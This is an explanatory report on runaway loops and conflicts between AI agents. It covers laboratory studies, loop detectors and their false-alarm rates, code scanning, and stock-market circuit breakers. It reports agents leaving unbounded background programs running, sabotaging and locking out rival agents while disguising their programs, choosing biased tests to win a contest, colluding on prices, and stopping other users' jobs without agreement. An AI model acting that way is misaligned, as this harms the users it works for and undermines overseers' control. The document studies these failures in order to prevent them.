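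The newest of these models dates from April 2026, and assistants on sale at the end of the year may run on later ones. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview's answers in automated interviews about its own situation tended to include a preference for being able to end conversations, and its most frequent suggested remedy was a tool for doing so. The reasons given were consent and harmful conversations, but the tool would also let two copies end a conversation about why they can't stop talking.

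## Have assistants with real tools run away?

Assistants with real tools have run away, but mostly in laboratories, and the best-known case was milder than its researchers first reported. Models that can only write text do little damage beyond the cost of the tokens. An assistant with an email account, timers and permission to run programs can also leave something running after the conversation ends, as happened in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory in February 2026.

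### Four attempts to start a loop

The researchers became interested in loops because of a false alarm. Some of their OpenClaw agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and the owner panicked and took down one of them, Flux. It later turned out that there was no loop, because a person had been joining in every few messages and prompting the agents to write more.

The researchers then tried four times to cause a runaway loop on the chat service Discord. Each time, the instructions came from someone who did not own the agents.

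The mildest case was a request to an agent called Ash to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked less and less often for about three minutes, then declared the files stable and stopped.

The next request was meant to trap Ash in a loop. Ash was to write the time of its latest check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file and trigger another. Instead of looping itself, Ash wrote two small programs to do the work, neither of which had a condition for ending, and announced that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. It still left both programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

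This outcome is arguably worse than a long conversation because a cap on tokens or messages would not have stopped it. Once the two programs had started, they ran without the language model and produced neither.

In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to discuss their recent projects. Flux received its own messages back, tagged with its user ID, and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in the channel to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash diagnosed the mistake precisely but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux recognized its error and ended the conversation. The cancelbot ARMM also reacted to its own output, but it did not recognize its error.

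The last attempt most resembled Marta and Joel's lunch. Whenever one agent posted a message, the other had to reply with its thoughts and a follow-up question, which keeps the reply ratio at one as long as both obey. The agents talked for about an hour and designed a protocol for coordinating agents. Then they shut down the scheduled jobs that ran the relay, without being told to.

The study's first version reported that the exchange lasted nine days or more and used about 60,000 tokens. The nine-day exchange mentioned alongside the lunch example comes from that version. The later version gives the duration as one hour and includes no token count. The team has been comparing its paper with the logs, and Agents of Chaos' *Suggestions* lists the proposed corrections, with a separate category for claims that the logs contradict.

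The old figures still illustrate how cheap a slow loop could be. A loop that used 60,000 tokens over nine days would average about 6,700 a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, it would cost less than a cent a day and six cents in total, so nobody would discover it from the bill.

### An agent that couldn't mute itself

Two other episodes in the same laboratory say more about everyday use, because nobody was trying to start a loop.

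Ash named six researchers in a public post without asking them. One of them, Alex, complained and kept demanding larger amends until Ash agreed to leave the server and stop talking to people there. It announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but each time somebody new addressed it, the software woke the model and Ash replied again. Ash could not filter incoming messages or stop its own processing, and only an administrator could remove it from the server. Shapira and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly calibrated agent would fail without an explicit way to opt out.

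This was merely awkward with people on the other side. If the other party had been an assistant with the same limitation, each announcement would have triggered another in reply.

The other episode began with an ordinary instruction to check email and respond when appropriate. The agent kept replying to messages it had already answered because the instruction included no rule for when a message was finished. The researchers first told the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread email. Getting the instruction right took several days.

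Between two assistants, this fault would make the number of replies grow exponentially. Suppose Marta's and Joel's assistants take turns checking their inboxes, and each answers every message there, old or new, at every check. Joel sends one email. Marta's assistant sends one reply and Joel's sends one back. Marta's inbox now holds two messages, so her assistant sends two replies, and Joel's, with three in its inbox, sends three. The next batches are 5, 8 and 13, each the sum of the two before it. After ten checks apiece, which takes five hours at one check every half hour, the assistants have sent 17,710 replies, all stemming from one email. Restricting both to unread messages lowers the reply ratio to one, which is a great improvement, but they would still keep exchanging thank-yous.

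Shapira and colleagues say they didn't try to estimate how often things go wrong. They were looking for single convincing examples and had invited twenty researchers to break the agents. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice that its agents are not meant for dealings with several people. Their test therefore doesn't reflect recommended use, but an assistant that bargains for its user has to deal with other people and their assistants.

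### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Agents can flood a shared service with requests even when they never talk to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

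One such program makes about 2.6 million requests a day, so a handful could reach that total within hours. It was sensible for each agent to ask often, because doing so made it more likely to catch a free slot. When every agent does this, none gains an advantage, but the flood of requests continues. As with Ash's file monitor, small programs did the repeating, so the agents' conversations would have shown little sign of it.

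Anthropic attributes this partly to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model in similar circumstances tend to do the same thing at the same time. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their new branch of a shared project the same name. This makes it more plausible that two assistants could keep yielding to each other at the same time, as in the Thursday and Friday example. Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models.

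The study also put three to eight agents in a market as competing sellers with identical wholesale costs. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls both collusion, but the second result is harder to interpret because sellers with identical costs would also reach identical prices if they competed fiercely. The price level matters more than the match, and Anthropic doesn't give it for these runs.

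### Three agents, three incompatible orders

The clearest case of agents locked in a damaging cycle comes from the same study, in a test that Anthropic says was inspired by behavior it had seen in real deployments. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 per model.

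Whenever one agent installed its version, it undid the work of another, which then reinstalled its own. This is a livelock, in which the agents stay busy but the software never settles in any language. The conflict escalated as agents of every model tested soon treated the others as deliberate saboteurs and began sabotaging them in turn. They locked each other out, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and disguised those programs to protect them.

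Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. A conflict could end by force, when one agent shut the others out, or by passivity, when all but one gave up. It could end in a truce that all three accepted, or it could fail to end at all. The differences between models were large:

- With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce.
- With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled, and each model left dozens of conflicts unresolved after four hours.
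- With Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, most conflicts settled within two hours.

The 98% is encouraging, but Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace, so a truce at the end doesn't rule out earlier damage. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action faster.

Force does stop a loop. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access and noted that this was very aggressive, but that the alternative might be "an infinite deploy war". However, all three agents can reason the same way.

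The truces also varied in quality. In many, the agents worked out that the others were just following conflicting orders, removed their own hostile programs and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents settled the conflict themselves with a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor it. The losers then gave up what their instructions required.

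That would have ended the loop in an orderly way, but a user whose assistant conceded might be unhappy with the result. If Marta's and Joel's assistants kept moving the same calendar entry back and forth, they could settle the dispute with a coin toss, but then either Marta or Joel would have a lunch on a day they had asked to keep free.

The three agents were always copies of the same model, with full control of a shared machine. Few personal assistants have that much power over one another. The test also guaranteed a conflict, so its percentages measure how disputes end, not how often they begin.

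### One agent each, or one for everybody

In most errands, users are in milder competition and a reasonable compromise exists. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured how much a group loses in such cases when each user has a separate agent instead of everyone sharing one. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and by default ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement, with up to five recent models.

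In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a token budget too small for all their overnight jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their changes merged into shared software before a deadline that not all of them could meet. In the third, a clinic was fully booked, and an urgent patient could get an appointment only if a routine patient's appointment moved. The table shows how the two Claude models did in each setting. The team's agents could message each other. For the first two settings, the figures are shares of the best achievable result. For the clinic, they show how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

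| Setting | Opus 5, one for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The teams lost in every setting, but seldom because they did too much. In the token-budget setting, larger groups mostly stalled. In teams of 4, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of the GPT-5.6-sol agents took at least one action. In teams of 16, only 10% and 25% did. So competition for a shared resource doesn't always lead to a flood like the one in Anthropic's job queue.

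Some agents interfered with each other by stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without agreement. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 agents about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never. The runs with interference usually scored higher.

Letting agents message each other didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for agents that could. Both groups could read shared notes about the patients, which may have been enough without messages.

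A seemingly sensible stopping rule also caused harm in the clinic. The researchers' software retired an agent for the rest of the run after five empty replies in a row. In the teams without messaging, it retired at least one GPT-5.6-terra agent in 118 of 120 runs. Some patients then called back with more information, and their agents no longer answered. At least 63 of 1,045 urgent patients had a call go unanswered for this reason, and none of them got an appointment in time. The rule would have done much less harm if the software had woken the agent whenever a patient called again.

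### The message that arrived too late

The fourth setting is the most relevant to personal assistants. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 users shared an errand, such as a food order with a spending limit, a restaurant reservation or a trip. One user in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and Paliskara and colleagues checked whether the final order respected it. A single agent followed the request about twice as often as a team did.

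In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, another assistant had passed the request to the agent that completed the purchase. But in only 47% to 67% of those runs had that agent received the message by the time it paid. The software delivered messages between turns, so an agent could pay while a message was still waiting.

The agents also undid each other's choices. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the special request, such as removing a dish the user wanted. In more than half of the Claude runs, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. Opus 5, one of the models tested, identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. They also do not say that the edits or the unsupported claims caused the failures.

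The best remedies depended on the setting. Here, the researchers tested them by rerunning team runs that had failed. With no changes, 45.5% of the Opus 5 reruns succeeded. That rose to 47.4% when only one lead agent could pay, and to 73.1% when an agent could not pay until it had read all its messages.

That last remedy could backfire if every new message blocks the payment again, because a group of assistants that keeps exchanging thank-yous may never order lunch. A cutoff for new messages would avoid this, but it would mean ignoring whatever arrives later.

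Teams also use a lot of tokens. One pass through 74 of the scenarios with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, an average of 46 million per scenario. Some of the clinic teams had as many as 52 agents, so arranging a lunch for two would use far fewer tokens. High token use alone doesn't prove that there was a runaway loop, because agents can use many tokens without one.

### Reports from ordinary users

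The evidence from outside the laboratory consists of a few bug reports and warnings. The most detailed is *multi agent error cascade when gateway posts error messages*, a second-hand copy of a report that a user filed with OpenClaw. Two agents shared a chat channel, and both failed to log in to a service they needed. The software posted an error message for one of them, which prompted the other to respond, but that attempt also failed and produced another error message. The user counted more than 1,000 messages posted within minutes.

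No language model wrote any of those messages. The login failed before the software loaded the agents' instructions, so, as the user pointed out, a rule about loops in those instructions would have been useless. Email's designers had solved this problem long before by forbidding servers to send a failure notice about a failure notice.

*Discord 安全配置指南*, a Chinese guide to using Discord safely from an open-source agent project, describes another incident. The project's agents began repeating each other's answers, then addressing each other by name. After someone used the tag that alerts everyone in a channel, the agents kept calling on one another until the channel was unusable. The guide attributes the loop to a combination of three settings.

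Its main advice is to let an agent reply to another agent only when addressed by name. If the Directorate of Ceremonial names the Ministry of War, the Ministry answers, and the exchange ends there because the answer names nobody. This lowers the reply ratio to zero after one answer. But the rule works only if agents leave names out of their answers, and the agents in this incident had started to include them routinely.

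Companies that run messaging services seem to take the risk seriously. Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication*, written for developers, warns of infinite reply loops and requires bots to handle each other's messages in a way that ends predictably. OpenClaw now has its own guard, which limits rapid exchanges between two bots but lets slower ones continue, according to its *Bot loop protection*. The Chinese edition, *bot loop protection*, gives sample settings of 20 messages in 60 seconds, followed by a one-minute pause.

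Such a guard would probably have contained the cascade of error messages. It would not stop the lunch thread, because Marta's and Joel's assistants take 30 seconds a turn and so send two messages a minute, a tenth of the sample limit. They could continue at that pace for months. The guard also works on pairs of bot accounts, so it might not recognize an assistant that writes from its user's address.

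Nobody seems to have measured how often loops occur in ordinary use. Bug reports aren't enough to calculate a rate, because people don't file one when a conversation ends normally. The reports are also probably biased toward fast, conspicuous failures, such as a thousand errors in a few minutes, because people can't report loops they haven't noticed. A company that runs assistants for millions of people could get a better estimate from its logs by counting the threads in which assistants have written the last 50 messages and no human has read any of them.

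## How can a loop be detected while it is running?

A useful detector has to identify a runaway loop long before the loop is obvious from the message log, while the exchange might still be an ordinary negotiation. It can use several signals, but each misses some kinds of loop.

### Counts and costs

The simplest signal is the number of messages, either in total or per minute. OpenClaw's guard, which limits a pair of bots to 20 messages in 60 seconds, counts messages in both directions and ignores their content, so it works for any topic. But the chat service has to identify both senders as bots. On Telegram, the guard doesn't count messages between two bots that post only under a channel's name.

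A rate limit misses slow loops. A limit on the total number of messages catches them eventually, but it would also interrupt the 200-message lease negotiation. Telegram advises developers to combine limits on rate, depth and time, and to apply the depth and time limits to each pair of bots as well as overall.

The length of a run is a less reliable sign of failure than some results suggest. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on recorded runs of two systems, and the best one judged 98% of the runs in one system correctly. It relied mainly on counts of steps and tools. But the researchers had labeled a run faulty if any agent or tool ran more than once, so those counts were bound to predict the label. By that standard, the lunch thread was faulty as soon as Marta's assistant wrote its second message. *Structural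 Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined customer-service agents that quietly give up. Failed runs were longer than successful ones in airline tasks but slightly shorter in retail tasks.

Spending can also signal a loop. Suppose Marta sets an alarm at $5 and her model costs $1 per million tokens. Her assistant does half the reading in the lunch thread, so its bill reaches $5 at about message 630. That takes five hours at 30 seconds a message, but six and a half days at 96 messages a day. The alarm would never go off for small background programs like the ones Ash left running, because they use no tokens.

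### An offer seen before

Software can also check whether an exchange has returned to an earlier state. It converts the current offers and the list of open issues into a fingerprint, a short code that is always the same for the same data. When Marta's and Joel's assistants kept swapping Thursday and Friday, they returned to their original state after two rounds, so the fingerprint would have repeated.

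If neither program has memory or randomness, a repeated state proves that they will loop forever. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes how three rule-based negotiators can get stuck this way. Two of them repeat old proposals, while the third keeps accepting an offer that one of the others keeps rejecting. A language model's output depends on the negotiation history and is partly random, so a repeated state is only a warning sign when the negotiators are language models.

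*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often single agents repeat themselves. It counted a step as a repeat if the agent had already used the same tool with the same arguments and got the same result. The small model Qwen3-8B repeated a step in 29.0% of its tasks when it could read its full history, and in 57.3% when the software summarized older steps. Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a repeat failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. About four in ten runs with a repeat still succeeded, so stopping at the first repeat would be too hasty. OpenHands, a coding agent mentioned in the paper, waits for four identical steps in a row.

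Some assistants already have such a check, but it wouldn't catch the lunch thread. According to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, the software can warn after 10 repeated tool calls and block them after 20 if the results are identical too. This check is off by default, except for a narrow version that is active just after the software shortens an overlong history. It also normally counts repeats only within a single run, and each thank-you starts a new run, so the count would reset each time. A detector for exchanges between assistants would have to store fingerprints for each contact across runs.

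It would also have to fingerprint the state of the negotiation rather than the text of the messages. In the lunch example, the state from the fourth message on is "Friday at one, noodle bar, nothing left to decide", however the assistants word their thanks. Extracting that from ordinary language takes another model, which can make mistakes. *LLM-X* (2026), a proposed exchange for personal assistants, avoids the problem by having them send offers as structured data, with separate fields for terms and deadlines. But fingerprinting the offers can't detect the loop in the concert ticket bidding, because every bid is new.

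### The same thing in other words

If the assistants don't exchange structured offers, a detector has to compare the text of their messages. Looking for exact repeats tends to detect a loop late. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that models that got stuck while reasoning alone repeated ideas in new words before they repeated sentences exactly.

A program can compare the meaning of texts by turning them into numbers, as Ko and Geiping did, and calculating a similarity score. The score is 1 for texts with the same numerical profile and near 0 for unrelated ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests suspecting a loop when consecutive actions score above 0.95.

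Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a similar rule on a model that kept revising its answers after criticism from a second model. The software stopped them once the answer's meaning had barely changed for two rounds in a row. On 60 questions, this used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But stopping after the first draft used 86% fewer tokens, with no loss of quality either, so these questions were an easy test for early stopping. Adding a model to grade every draft used more than twice as many tokens as always running six rounds.

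Messages can also be similar when a negotiation is making progress. "We can offer $72.50" and "We can offer $76.25" are almost the same sentence, but the second brings the bicycle sale closer to a deal. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that successive messages between models are more alike than those in human group chats, so a similarity threshold based on human conversation would cause further false alarms.

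The opposite error occurs when the wording changes but the substance doesn't. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Nakatsu and Wang (2026) had agents try to get a meeting from a scripted gatekeeper. The agents often fell into what the researchers call polite loops, sending fluent, on-topic messages that repeated a rejected approach. A fixed rule that counted consecutive rejections ended these runs without judging the wording.

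### A gap that stops closing

In bargaining, the best measure of progress is the gap between the two offers, because both offers can change without the gap narrowing. *Sharing the Road* (2026) describes a simulated negotiation between an automated vehicle and a human-driven one in which one side steadily lowered its claim while the other raised its own by about as much. Both kept giving reasons, but they never got closer to a deal.

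The shrinking of the gap between offers should be measured as a percentage. In the bicycle sale, each assistant halves its distance to its user's limit every round. If the seller's limit is $85 and the buyer's is $80, no deal is possible. If the seller's limit is $79.50 instead, the assistants agree in the seventh round. An alarm for gaps that shrink by less than $1 a round goes off in the sixth round of both sales, so it would interrupt the second sale just before the deal. An alarm for gaps that shrink by less than 20% a round goes off in the fifth round of the first sale and never in the second.

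When there is no price to track, the software can count open issues instead. In the lunch example, no issues are left after the fourth message, so every later message is suspect. Drift is harder to catch because it creates new issues. A dozen messages about Joel's vegetarian menu might each settle a small question and look like steady progress.

### What three ratios reveal

A rising price needs a different measure, the gain. In the invented log of the ticket bidding below, each assistant beats the last bid by 10%.

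| Sender | Message | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's assistant | We'd like to offer $20.00. | $20.00 |
| Joel's assistant | Joel is happy to pay $22.00. | $22.00 |
| Marta's assistant | Our new bid is $24.20. | $24.20 |
| Joel's assistant | We can go to $26.62. | $26.62 |
| Marta's assistant | Please put us down for $29.28. | $29.28 |
| Joel's assistant | In that case, $32.21. | $32.21 |
| Marta's assistant | Marta can manage $35.43. | $35.43 |

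Exact matching doesn't detect this loop, because no two messages are the same even with the numbers removed. But dividing each of Marta's bids by her previous one gives 1.21 three times in a row. At that rate, ten more rounds would take her bid to about $238.

One ratio would not be enough. If both assistants raised the bid by a fixed $2 instead, Marta's bids would be $20, $24, $28 and $32. The first ratio would be 1.20, almost the same as before, but the next two would be 1.17 and 1.14. Falling ratios mean that percentage growth is slowing, while constant ratios mean that growth is exponential, as with the fly book. Two determined fans bidding by hand in steps of 10% would also produce constant ratios, so the ratios can't show whether anybody wants to pay the price.

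The same division works for message counts. In the group lunch thread, it would reveal a ratio of four after only 21 messages.

### How accurate are the detectors?

Few detectors of agent loops have published accuracy figures. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 1,575 recorded runs of a stock-market assistant, 57 of which contained a useless cycle. A similarity test alone found 52 of the 57 but raised 267 false alarms, mainly because price tables for different companies looked alike. A search for repeated sequences of steps found 88% of the cycles, but only 30% of its alarms were correct.

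The two methods worked best together, with the software first looking for a repeated sequence and then checking whether the content repeated too. This caught 86% of the cycles, and 62% of the alarms were right. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers report the thresholds that worked best on the same runs. They also tested finished recordings and leave detection during a run to future work.

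Naagarajan and Streif rebuilt this detector and tried it on their customer-service agents. Given one failed and one successful run, it ranked the failed one as more suspicious 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent can fail by giving up, without repeating anything, so this isn't a fair test of loop detection. Their own detector reached 79% using measurements from inside the model, which users of commercial models usually can't get.

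Asking another language model whether a run has gone wrong is easier, but it can give a false sense of security. Naagarajan and Streif found that one such judge classified 99% of runs as failures. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) gave a judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it would have flagged exactly as many of the matching fault-free runs because its input was the same in both cases.

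### Why most alarms are false

Even with a far better detector, most alarms would be false, because loops are presumably rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is a runaway loop, a detector that catches 99% of loops and raises a false alarm in 1% of other conversations would produce about 100 false alarms for each loop it catches.

Of a million conversations, 100 are loops, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the other 999,900, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct. If Marta's assistant has 20 conversations a day, she gets a false alarm about every five days and a real loop about every 500 days. She would probably stop reading the alarms long before the first real one.

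The combined detector that George and colleagues tested would do worse. It raised false alarms in about 2% of the healthy runs, so if one run in 10,000 were a loop, roughly one alarm in 230 would be right. In the test, 62% of its alarms were right because useless cycles were much more common, at 3.6% of the runs. Naagarajan and Streif report the same effect for their detector. When it raises false alarms in 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alarms are right if one run in 20 fails, but only 6% are right if one in 100 fails.

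Waiting makes a detector's alarms more reliable, because most ordinary conversations end while loops keep running. Suppose that only one ordinary conversation in 1,000 reaches 50 messages. Of the original million, about 1,000 ordinary conversations and all 100 loops are still running by then. If the first detector checks only these, it raises about 10 false alarms and 99 correct ones, so about 90% of its alarms are correct. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because long negotiations are the ordinary conversations most likely to resemble loops. Waiting also doesn't help with the concert ticket, which costs more than $2,000 by message 50.

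When only one alarm in a hundred is right, the first response should be minor and reversible. The software might hold the next message for ten minutes, or add the thread to a list for a person to review. Cancelling a lunch or blocking a contact at every alarm would disrupt about 100 ordinary conversations for each loop it stopped. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, and keeping a record of the alarms so that nobody can quietly discard them.

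But something has to act on the alarm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In a third of them, something in the system detected the problem, but that never led to a fix.

### Checking the code before release

Developers can find some loops before an assistant runs. Hou, Wang and colleagues built a tool for this, IAL-Scan (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loops"), and described it in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (July 2026).

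The tool reads a project's Python code and lists the model calls, tool calls, loops, limits and any stored text that grows. It then maps which steps can lead to which others. Many of these connections are hidden inside frameworks, which are ready-made libraries for building agents, so the researchers gave the tool information about how eight of them work. The tool searches the map for paths that return to their starting point, and reports a path if each pass can trigger costly steps or add to the stored text and no effective limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on what the model writes doesn't count as a limit, for the same reason that "Stop when the conversation seems finished" isn't a stopping rule.

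This search produced 340 candidates in 6,549 projects. A language model narrowed them down to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects. Fourteen of the 68 were conversations between agents with no turn limit. One of the other cases was a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If its model returns an empty answer, the assistant adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again, repeating this until it gets a non-empty answer.

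The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total. This figure does not measure how often assistants run away, because a confirmed finding means that the code would allow an endless loop, not that one has occurred. The tool also misses some cases. Hou and colleagues found seven more by checking what two other methods had reported, and when they repeated the language-model step, it kept only 64 of the 68 the first time and 60 the second.

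Hou and colleagues deliberately leave out exchanges that merely make no progress, because they can't be identified from the code. Scanning the code would also miss the lunch thread because neither assistant's code contains the loop by itself. In the code for Marta's assistant, a message arrives, the model writes a reply, the software sends it and the run ends. The code for Joel's assistant looks the same. The loop forms only when the two exchange mail, and neither project contains the other's code. A scanner could instead flag any assistant that answers messages without a limit per contact, but it would then flag a great many assistants that never enter a runaway loop.

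### Who can see the loop

Once the assistants are running, different observers see different parts of an exchange.

| Observer | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's assistant | Its own messages, instructions and costs | Joel's limits, or whether a program wrote his messages |
| Marta and Joel together | Both sides' instructions, limits and costs | Exchanges between other people |
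| The message platform | Who writes to whom, and how often | Instructions, costs, and exchanges on other services |

Marta's assistant has enough information to notice the thank-yous or the rising bids. Marta and Joel could also recognize at once that the bicycle sale is hopeless if they were willing to share their limits.

A loop among three or more assistants is harder to detect from inside than a loop between two. If Marta's assistant writes only to Joel's, Joel's only to the restaurant's and the restaurant's only to Marta's, none of them ever gets a reply from the one it wrote to. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues for a separate observer because each agent sees only its own part of a conversation. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company where 45 agents pass cases around in circles.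 The pattern would be visible in a central record of who hands work to whom, but not in separate records. Personal assistants have no such record unless they all use the same platform.

A platform can count messages using only their senders, recipients and times. To measure how similar the messages are or the gap between offers, it would have to read the messages, including those of people like Joel who never agreed to Marta's choice of detector. Naagarajan and Streif, who used only public test data, note that monitoring real logs would require data protection, including users' rights to see and delete their data.

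Fingerprints offer only partial protection. If Marta and Joel share ten free lunch hours, the platform could compute the fingerprint of each hour and see which one matches. The assistants can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. More simply, Marta's assistant, which has already read the thread, can calculate the gap or the price ratios itself and send only an alarm. The platform then just has to count messages, although even a count could reveal that Marta writes to a divorce lawyer every evening.

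## What do stock-market trading halts show about circuit breakers?

A circuit breaker suspends an automatic exchange when it crosses a measured limit, whereas a detector can only raise an alarm. The circuit breaker also sets terms for resuming. US stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the 1987 crash. They provide the longest record of interrupting automatic parties that react to each other, and the results are mixed.

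### Fourteen seconds in May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes, an episode now called the flash crash. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes much of that account and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

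The crash started in the market for E-Minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

This rule is risky because volume also includes contracts that traders pass on to each other. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first and then began selling them to each other. According to the joint report, they traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The fund's program reacted to the higher volume by selling faster.

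Suppose traders resell each contract the program sells *h* times within the minute. Each contract then adds 1 + *h* to the volume, and the program sells another 0.09 × (1 + *h*) contracts in the next minute. This factor, the gain of the loop, is 0.99 if traders resell each contract ten times and 1.08 if they resell it eleven times. With a gain above 1, the program's sales would grow from one minute to the next. The real market was far more complicated, but the calculation shows how other programs can speed up a seller just by trading among themselves.

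By 2:45:28, the E-Mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, then paused trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade in which each fall in price triggers more automatic sales. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it then rose 6.4% in 23 minutes.

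The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and, according to the joint report, kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose. The pause therefore probably worked by giving buyers time to come back, since it did not remove the seller. The regulators' explanation, reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010), is that a pause lets traders reconsider their strategies and lets programs reset their parameters.

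A single recovery doesn't prove that the pause caused it, since such low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. CME Group, the exchange's owner, reports that futures stopped falling at the pause, while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling. In another account, CME Group says that Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture shares fell further after futures had started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading in all three, but other exchanges could keep trading them. This is useful evidence, though CME Group was praising its own product, and an index contract may recover sooner than a single stock for other reasons. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had no such stake, also recommend short pauses if exchanges coordinate how trading reopens. They conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

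### Private pauses and canceled trades

Many trading firms had their own circuit breakers that day. When one firm stops trading, it barely affects the others. But the regulators found that many firms withdrew at about the same time to protect themselves. This left few buyers for anyone who still wanted to sell, which made the crash worse.

Some sell orders then reached "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post because they must always quote a price. A dealer might offer to buy a $40 share for a penny, without expecting anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

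The exchanges agreed that day to cancel these trades. An early SEC count found 286 affected securities, and the joint report later raised the number to 326. The 60% cutoff was simple to apply but arbitrary. If a share had been trading at $40, a panicked sale at $15 was canceled, but one at $17 was final.

Canceling a trade can hurt someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader buys a share at $15 and resells it at $30 a minute later. If the exchanges cancel the purchase but not the sale, the trader owes a share and may have to pay $40 for it. Traders told regulators that uncertainty about cancellations affected their willingness to trade, which matters most in a crash, when the market needs buyers. In September 2010 the SEC approved more objective rules for deciding which trades to cancel.

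### Three kinds of limit

The US had market-wide circuit breakers in May 2010, but that month's flash crash did not trigger them. The first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell only about 9%. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

Regulators therefore added a breaker for single stocks. At first, it paused trading in a stock for five minutes if the price had moved 10% in the previous five. Price bands later replaced this breaker. Sidley Austin's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes the market-wide halts and the price bands as they stood in March 2020, when trading halted across the market on four days. The table also lists a third device, which brokers apply before an order reaches an exchange.

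| Device | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | All US stock trading stops for 15 minutes, except late in the day |
| Market-wide closure | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Price band | A stock reaches a set distance from its average price over the last five minutes | Trades outside the band are impossible, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge |
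| Pre-trade limit | An order is too large, badly priced or a duplicate, or would exceed a spending limit | The broker's software doesn't send it |

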